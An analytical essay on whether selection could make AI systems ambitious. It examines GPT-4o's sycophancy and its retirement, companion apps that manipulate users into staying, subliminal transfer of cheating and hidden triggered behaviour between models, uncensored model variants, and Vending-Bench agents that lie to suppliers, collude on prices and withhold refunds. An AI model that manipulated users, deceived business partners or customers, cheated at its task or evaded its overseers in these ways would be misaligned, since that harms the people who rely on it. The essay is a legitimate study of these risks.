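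A kludge is enough to explain everything OpenAI has published about the April update. The company added a reward for pleasing users, and the resulting model pleased them too much. To show that the model was a fitness-seeker or schemer, a tester would have to find it choosing influence over flattery when the two conflict.

The behavioural selection model is more useful for designing such tests than for predicting their results. It leaves out what an AI system might conclude by reflecting on its own goals, though the follow-up post concedes that this reflection may be the main source of the system's motivations. The post also says that culture strongly shapes people's motives, and will probably shape those of AI systems in a similar way once they can remember more and communicate better with each other.

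### Removal, protest and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. The full sample came from 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the campaigners rather than ChatGPT users in general.

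Speakers of other languages were attached to the model too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing a model that felt like a friend. Others mostly resented having no choice. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), Lai found that posts describing the change as imposed or forced made claims about rights and consent twice as often.

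OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the reversal took 24 hours and Clubic says five days, perhaps because one counts to the promise and the other to the restored access. Users' attachment therefore protected the model from removal, at least for a while. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its retirement.

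The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which relays a report in Wired, describes Chinese users writing to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

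OpenAI (2026) gave low use as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Clubic points out that this could still mean 800,000 people. The figure is also a poor measure of people's preferences, because OpenAI had already made another model the default and restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. In its *Model release notes*, OpenAI also gives limited use as its reason for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5. Use therefore helps determine which old models OpenAI keeps, although OpenAI chooses which model people see first.

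Part of GPT-4o's character survived. OpenAI says its users' feedback helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the warmth of the answers. Wu notes that OpenAI also presented lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It is uncertain whether OpenAI can keep the warmth while reducing the dependence, because warmth may be what people come to depend on.

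### Personas that lead users to copy them

Users of GPT-4o also spread personas that OpenAI had not chosen to release. A persona is one of the many characters a language model can play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn from their training text to simulate these characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A user's prompts can bring out others.

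Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a family of personas that appear to lead their users to make more of them. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. In a typical case from spring 2025, a user announces that their ChatGPT has "awakened". The persona writes about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals, and the user starts posting its texts. Many users then share "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others make "spores", longer records that let them recreate a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Some post manifestos meant to reach the training data of future models.

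If this is accurate, it is closer to blind selection than anything OpenAI did. Seeds differ, people share some more than others, and a persona produced by a seed can help write new ones. Seeds spread as text, without any copying of GPT-4o's weights, so retiring GPT-4o doesn't eliminate a seed that also works on rival models.

The evidence is suggestive but weak. Lopez does not count the accounts that fitted the pattern, and because she was looking for it, her cases cannot show how common it was. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona that felt right to her. She did not compare them with ordinary mystical prompts, which might work as well. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives more examples but uses Lopez's vocabulary, so it is probably not independent confirmation. In *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, another writer observes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly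 descriptive and asks what the idea would predict.

Her dating of the personas is more useful. She found almost none before January 2025 and a surge at the beginning of April, too early for the notorious update of 25 April to have caused it. She suspects an update of 27 March. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, which also suggests an early start. According to The Decoder, the rollback at the end of April returned users to the March version. So if Lopez is right, when OpenAI withdrew the version that annoyed people, it restored the one that had set off the personas.

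A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the word "parasite", arguing that people who believe a chatbot is sentient and in need may copy its texts out of misguided altruism. The commenter compared an account that leaves out these beliefs to a history of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't stop something from being a parasite, and that many of these users were also moved by a sense of their own importance, which the persona had encouraged. Selection requires only that people copy some texts more than others. Their beliefs explain why they do, and a persona that claims to be suffering may spread better than one that doesn't, whether or not the claim is true.

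Whether the copying shows ambition depends on whether the user or the model started it. When a user asks for an awakened AI and then shows it off, the model has done what the user asked. Lopez grants that this often happens, though she also thinks that most of these users were not the sort to start such projects by themselves. The test would be to give the model ordinary work, such as a tax question, and count how often it suggests that the user post a prompt recreating it. If it did so regularly, that would be ambition. Lopez reports no such count, and her best guess is that most of these personas spread without malicious intent.

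### Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Better measurements exist for companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. In their data from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

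The researchers then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two people classified the replies, counting one as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described holding the user back by force.

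| App | Manipulative answers to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. The average would be 31% if it included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

To find out whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies, five of them manipulative. After the neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase in engagement at 14 times. People stayed out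 of curiosity after the hint of something more to come and wrote back to the pushier replies out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

Another experiment tested whether such replies would drive users away. The researchers showed 1,137 people one of these replies from a fictional app and asked, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 for the neutral reply and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm. For the hint of something more to say, it was 43, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This hint was also the most effective tactic, so a company that chose its replies by time spent in the app would tend to adopt it, and might never see a rise in cancellations that would lead it to stop.

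These were short chats between strangers and a test chatbot, and what people say about cancelling may differ from what they do. The audit also can't establish where the manipulation came from. A designer may have written it into the instructions, training on engagement may have produced it, or the chatbots may have been imitating clingy characters in fiction. The study doesn't show that the more manipulative apps grow faster, which selection among apps would require. Chai and PolyBuzz both make money from advertisements and premium features, yet Chai's manipulation rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, so the incentive evidently leaves developers some freedom.

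### From attachment to ambition

People rewarded GPT-4o for its agreeableness and its ability to form an attachment, and neither trait involves acquiring anything beyond what the task requires.

Influence over users is the difficult case. A chatbot that makes people dependent on it has more influence than it needs to answer their questions, and it could count as ambitious if it cultivated that dependence across many kinds of task. On a companion app, though, the operator may want the chatbot to keep users talking, in which case it is doing its job even if that harms them. OpenAI did not want users to depend on GPT-4o, so there is a stronger case for calling that influence excessive. But the known facts fit a model that learned to please and attracted people who were lonely or already fond of it. An ambitious agent could exploit such attachments later, for example by asking users to protest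 on its behalf. The protest of August 2025 shows that this can work, but not that GPT-4o tried it.

### How far OpenAI was in control

Boudry and Friederich answer the selection argument by saying that people decide which systems continue. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update supports them. Four days after starting to release the update, the company removed it, even though it had won the company's own user tests. OpenAI then changed the tests that the next candidate had to pass. A trait that spreads because a developer mismeasures it can disappear once the developer corrects the mistake.

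The withdrawal was easy in one respect, because the flattery had become a public embarrassment and keeping it would have hurt OpenAI more than removing it. A trait that harms people but that they continue to like would be a harder test. Users' attachment to GPT-4o comes closer to that, and OpenAI acted more slowly in that case. It reversed its first attempt to remove the model and succeeded only when few people still used it and a replacement was ready. By then it was also facing lawsuits over users' deaths. Clubic reports that in several of these cases the person had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length.

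Even after temporarily restoring GPT-4o for subscribers, OpenAI kept a good deal of control over when they could use it. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Subscribers who selected GPT-4o therefore did not always get it in the conversations for which some of them wanted it most.

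OpenAI also controls the remaining copies, which developers reach through its programming interface. On 17 February 2026, it removed the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, and Wu notes that no dated copy of that late version is available. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original May 2024 GPT-4o and customers' fine-tuned variants among the models due to shut down on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o's removal from the interface.

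OpenAI can retire GPT-4o because it alone holds the weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal by campaigners, dated 7 October 2026, that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with enough hardware could run, copy and retrain the model, and the company could no longer retire it.

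## Model families on Hugging Face: what fine-tuned variants inherit

Many other developers publish their models' weights from the start. Most of these models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download a model, change it and upload the result. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the one they started from, so the site holds the largest public record of which models descend from which.

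That record is relevant to one of the main replies to the selection argument, that AI systems lack the right kind of heritable variation. Boudry and Friederich argue that computers copy too exactly, that new systems arrive in designed leaps, and that traits pass too freely between lineages for AI to evolve as animals do. Knowing how developers make one model from another helps to test their argument.

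### How one model gives rise to another

A developer trains a base model from scratch, usually on an enormous amount of text. Other people then derive new models from it, mostly in four ways.

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to make a child model from a parent, and the child keeps whatever the new training doesn't alter. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs less computation, freezes them and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how complex the change can be. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 add-on has only 65,536.

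Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often ones with the same base. The simplest method is to average them. If the parents are the base plus a change *a* and the base plus a change *b*, their average is the base plus (*a* + *b*)/2. The merged model keeps everything the parents had in common and half of what each had added, though halving a change in the weights does not necessarily halve its effect on behaviour.

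Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for a laptop. The compressed model behaves almost like the original.

In distillation, by contrast, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an older one (the teacher). The student need not receive any of the teacher's weights, and the two may have quite different designs. The student picks up behaviour that the teacher's outputs display, and sometimes behaviour that they don't appear to display.

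### The family trees of 1.86 million models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the parent tags in the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned variants and the other 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the tree still reaches a fifth generation. Some other lineages are almost 40 generations deep.

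Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their metadata, which they treated as the models' DNA. A model's metadata is a short text that lists such things as its licence, languages, task and software. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one per term, giving rare terms more weight. They then compared two models by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the terms appear in the same proportions and 0 if the models share no terms. Two other measures gave similar patterns, as did a comparison of the model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. They used only fine-tuned variants for this part of the study because merged models have several parents, and compressed copies and LoRA add-ons rarely have descendants.

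Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, which is the minimum Godfrey-Smith requires for heredity. The resemblance weakened as the number of generations between two models grew. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce.

A shared shift can explain why siblings are closer to each other than to their parent. Suppose every child differs from its parent by the same shift *s*, plus its own random deviation with variance σ². The average squared distance is then *s*² + σ² between parent and child, and 2σ² between siblings, because the shared shift cancels out. Siblings are therefore closer whenever *s*² is greater than σ². Without a shared shift, the squared distance between siblings would be twice that between parent and child. So the people who fine-tune a model must be changing its metadata in largely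 the same direction.

Laufer and colleagues also followed individual traits from parent to child:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases, usually because a restrictive or commercial licence gives way to a freer one |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases, for example from translation to text generation |
| Languages | Fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English alone |
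| Model card | About half as long, and more often written by software |

The licence changes are surprising because some of them seem to break the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include the agreement. Yet when children of Gemma models carry a different licence, it is most often Apache or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. It is also possible that uploaders have not read the terms.

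These drifts are evidence of heredity and of mutation in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence of selection. They are differences between parent models and their own children, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would mean that models with freer licences have more descendants than models with stricter ones, which could be true or false regardless of how models change from parent to child.

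Software may also explain part of the pattern. About 30% of derived models have a notice on their cards that a program generated the card, and a program that fills in metadata will leave the same terms on every model it handles. The trees are incomplete because they include only the relationships that uploaders recorded.

The more serious limit for the question of ambition is that metadata doesn't measure how a model behaves. An uploader can copy a tag from a parent model to a child that behaves quite differently, or change the licence without changing the weights. The study doesn't measure whether a model takes more access or resources than its task needs.

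### Inheritance in what models do

Other researchers have reconstructed family trees from models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from population genetics, treating prompts as genes and the words (or parts of words) that models add to them as variants of those genes. It has each model continue the same prompts many times, then calculates a genetic distance from how often the continuations match. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from models' behaviour. The tree broadly recovers the order in which models appeared, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. Descent therefore leaves traces in behaviour as well as in labels, but a general similarity in how two models write doesn't establish that one inherited any particular habit from the other.

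Fine-tuning also creates unplanned differences between variants. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests on 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. The harmfulness of a model's answers depended on the data and the length of training, and it varied even between models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Some of this variation may be noise in the measurements, which the study also found to be unreliable, but developers still shouldn't expect repeated fine-tuning of the same model on the same data to produce equally safe models.

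### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student shared the teacher's base model but was not given the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each.

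In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. The numbers must therefore have contained a trace of the teacher's preference that a human reader would not notice.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether students also inherit a tendency to cheat, which is closer to the worry about selection than a harmless liking for wolves. In their chess environment, the opponent is so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game, had it produce 100,000 number sequences, and trained three students on them. The students cheated in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers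 that had not been steered towards cheating cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a conditional behavior. Their teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Student models trained on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was male or missing. A student could therefore inherit a trait that stays hidden until something triggers it.

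This is real heredity, but it is incomplete. The chess students acquired only about half of their teacher's extra cheating. If each student became the next teacher and passed on half, an eighth would be left after three generations. Selection would have to be very strong to make up for such losses. In the earlier example of agents A, B and C, a loss of 6.25% per generation was enough to cancel the effect of selection.

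*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines 30 colour preferences and finds that a student may also acquire a preference similar but not identical to its teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

### When the hidden channel fails

The most important condition for transfer is that teacher and student have the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% correct after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model trained by an ordinary teacher. This second student could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

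Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This vector makes the model talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student model that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, and so comes to like owls too. The numbers don't have this effect on a different model, because the same concept corresponds to a different vector there. The explanation also predicts which traits won't transfer. For four of the 16 animals in one test (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector directly had no effect on the model's preference, and students didn't learn the preference from numbers either. The explanation may not cover every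 case, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector could not reproduce all of the letter-counting skill their best students had picked up.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. In the wolf experiment, it was strongest at LoRA rank 32 and had almost disappeared at rank 512. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. Dubiński and colleagues passed on more complex traits, but they used LoRA for all their students, so their results can't rule out that the effect depends on low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not say how that service works.

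The student's instructions can make an even larger difference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt.

Developers also have some ways to find and block hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify them from a student's LoRA weights, without access to the training data. It also cites earlier work in which most of the transfer disappeared when researchers excluded from training the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

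Subliminal learning could therefore spread unwanted traits, mainly between closely related models that developers train cheaply. Hugging Face hosts many such models. But as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. None of the experiments involved a model that gathered resources or copied itself.

### The objections to heredity

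Boudry and Friederich point out that evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. In cells with a nucleus, the mutation rate is at most about one in ten billion base pairs per generation, and those mutations supply much of the variation that selection works on. They class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution, because some spread more than others but the copies don't mutate.

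This fairly describes running instances of a model, which are all alike, but not the families on Hugging Face, where people copy a model exactly and then change it on purpose. Copying errors are a negligible source of variation there, but fine-tuning and merging supply plenty, including unintended differences in safety. Exact copying even helps heredity, since traits already in the weights don't fade when the weights are copied between computers. So the objection from exact copying fails. Boudry and Friederich could still reply that people direct most of these changes, but they would then be arguing about who controls the variation, having accepted that it exists.

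The argument that AI can change by designed leaps is stronger. Engineers can replace an entire system at once, whereas animals evolve mostly by small changes to what was there before. AI lineages also change in small steps between leaps, sometimes for dozens of generations, but a base model trained from scratch inherits no weights from the old one.

Hendrycks's point that reused data and methods also carry traits is a partial answer. A new model trained on records of an old agent collecting passwords it didn't need may learn to do the same. Because the behaviour is visible in the text, it can pass between models with different bases, but a developer who looks for it can remove it. The hidden route would be harder to police, but in experiments so far it has failed between models with different bases. A new base model therefore probably blocks hidden habits, though visible ones can get through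 if nobody checks the data. This makes it harder for ambition to build up over many generations, as the selection argument requires, unless developers keep training new models on unexamined records of old ones.

The objection that traits pass between lineages is the weakest. Such horizontal transmission is common. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies with closed models often adopt techniques from open ones, and that open research draws on improvements in closed systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. But they concede that bacteria also exchange genes on a large scale, and bacteria evolve very effectively. Antibiotic resistance spreads quickly among them partly because useful genes can move between strains. Tangled lineages make it hard to say which model family is winning, but an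 individual trait can still become more common.

Horizontal transmission affects which traits spread. A company that copies a whole model gets everything in the weights, including any hitchhiking traits, while a company that copies only a training method leaves most of those traits behind. If ambition is a hitchhiking trait, borrowing between companies will tend to separate it from whatever makes an agent popular. If ambition is itself the reason an agent succeeds, competitors may copy it too.

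### Whether people prefer models with fewer safeguards

Heritable variation becomes a problem only if the worrying variants also spread more than others. Hugging Face has many "uncensored" variants, models from which someone has deliberately removed the training to refuse harmful requests. They offer a rough test of Hendrycks's premise that competition weakens safety, though they are not ambitious and are, if anything, more obedient than the originals.

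*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identifies 8,608 repositories of models modified to remove safeguards and tests 20 of the models on unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by people other than the original makers. A model can therefore remain available after its original is deleted. One account that made 11% of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies in other accounts and on other sites don't depend on it.

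It is less clear that people choose these models because they lack safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) finds 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models raise that average. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten must account for at least a seventh of all downloads of uncensored models.

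Downloads are a poor measure of popularity. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. To correct for this, they counted each user at most once a day for each model, and for some analyses ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Their data average roughly 2,600 downloads per model. The two studies counted different things, so this figure doesn't show that uncensored models are six times as popular.

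A fair comparison would match each uncensored model with its parent, or with a sibling that kept its safeguards, and the two models would be similar in age and equally easy to run. None of these counts is matched this way, so they can't establish that removing safeguards increases a model's fitness.

Evidence on reuse suggests that convenience matters more. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install, matured. This was a few months before a new tool made safeguards much easier to remove and the output of uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. One family of models accounts for 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

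Uncensored variants have hardly spread where companies host the models themselves. OpenRouter is a large service through which developers pay to use many companies' models. In October 2025 it listed 529 models, only one of which was uncensored, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. That may reflect the hosts' policies as much as their customers' wishes, but either way people were deciding which variants to offer.

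## Experiments in which models compete for customers, votes and profit

Experiments can come closer than download counts to showing whether a model spreads because it behaves badly, since the researchers decide what the models compete for and can read everything they write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the text that won over an audience and checked whether the models became less honest. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents for safety, has models run vending machines for a simulated year. It reports both what the models earn and how they treat customers, suppliers and rivals.

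### Training on what wins over an audience

El and Zou set three tasks. For sales, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. For elections, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. For social media, it turned a news article into a post meant to collect likes. El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to the source in every task.

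The researchers trained two small models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the audience, taking on 20 characters like Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou used these choices to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of both messages, so it could learn why the audience preferred one.

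Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for bad conduct by answering a fixed question for each type. The question about disinformation, for example, asked only whether a message contained figures that were not in the source. Text feedback gave these results:

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Conduct measured | Before training | After training |
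|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The share of campaign speeches with populist language rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the share of posts encouraging something unsafe rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Conduct got worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, where its posts won more likes and contained fewer invented figures. Rejection fine-tuning also made conduct worse in nine of the ten combinations.

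Some of these changes are small in absolute terms. The largest relative rise, 188.6% for Qwen on social media, was from about 17 posts with invented figures to about 49. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. Chance could easily produce that difference. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

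The paper's abstract also pairs mismatched figures. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the 14% rise came from text feedback. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

Greater dishonesty often did not bring greater success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the training method, yet its sales hardly changed. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With these buyers, Qwen gained 4 to 8 points in sales while its misrepresentation rose by only 6% to 9%. If misrepresentation drove sales, Qwen's sales should have grown more in the first experiments.

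Other results were also weaker with the second audience. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased by almost a fifth on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches remained about as common, and posts encouraging unsafe acts became slightly rarer.

### How an invented detail spreads

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of. After text feedback, the model described a "soft and flexible silicone material", although silicone doesn't appear in the product description.

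Training can produce false claims without anybody asking for them. Suppose the model writes two pitches for a product, and one happens to include a made-up detail about what the product is made of. The simulated customers see the pitches but not the original description, so they can't check the claim. The detail makes the product sound more specific, so slightly more of them choose that pitch. Training then makes everything in the winning pitch more likely, whether true or false. The prompt still includes an instruction to stay faithful to the description, but nothing in the training penalises the model for ignoring it.

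A simple calculation shows how fast this can work. Let *p* be the share of messages with an invented detail, and *w* the chance that such a message beats an honest one. If the model writes two messages at a time, the share among the winners is:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If 2% of messages contain an invention and those messages win 60% of the time against honest ones, they make up 2.4% of the winners. Even if they always won, they would make up just under 4%. One round of copying the winners can therefore at most double the share of messages that show a rare behavior.

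Qwen's invented figures on social media rose 2.4-fold after rejection fine-tuning, more than this calculation allows. The training probably strengthened a broader tendency, perhaps an urgent style full of specifics, that also produces invented figures. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help to check this, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained originals and with each other.

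The misrepresentation they measured also explains little of the success. In a test with 38 real people, Llama's pitches after text feedback beat the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches in the main experiment. If all of those had won, instead of half, they would have raised a 50% win rate by just 1.3 points. People evidently liked the new pitches for other reasons, and the dishonesty mostly accompanied the success without causing it. A developer might therefore be able to remove it without losing many sales.

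El and Zou also acknowledge that real people can draw on what they know and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. Developers can refuse to help as well. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social-media tasks.

These experiments show how an audience's choices can change a single model during training, much as users' ratings changed GPT-4o. They don't show customers choosing between models, and they cover only one round of training, while selection requires successive generations.

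### A simulated year with a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) began as a test of whether an agent can do a simple job for a long time without losing track. It was also relevant to safety from the start, because a dangerous system could use the ability to acquire capital and manage resources.

In the current version, an agent starts with $500. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. According to the instructions, the only measure of success is the bank balance at the end of the year.

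A competitive version, the Arena, places several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. In games held in the summer of 2026, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, according to Inc. Russia. They could also complain to management, which never acted on their complaints.

Claude Opus 5 (from Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI) and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) took part in those games. In one, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

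If three sellers had been sharing customers equally, one that broke the agreement by charging a cent less could have taken every customer and almost tripled its profit for a day. But the advantage disappeared as soon as the others responded.

### Whether the honest models earned less

The table compares nine models tested in different rounds in 2026. The balances are averages from the version in which each model runs a machine alone, while the examples of conduct come from both versions.

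| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games; lied to suppliers; ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Used deception and sought power over rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
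| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke two agreements with rivals; paid $655 in refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed a price cartel; promised a refund and withheld it |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully; never accepted collusion |

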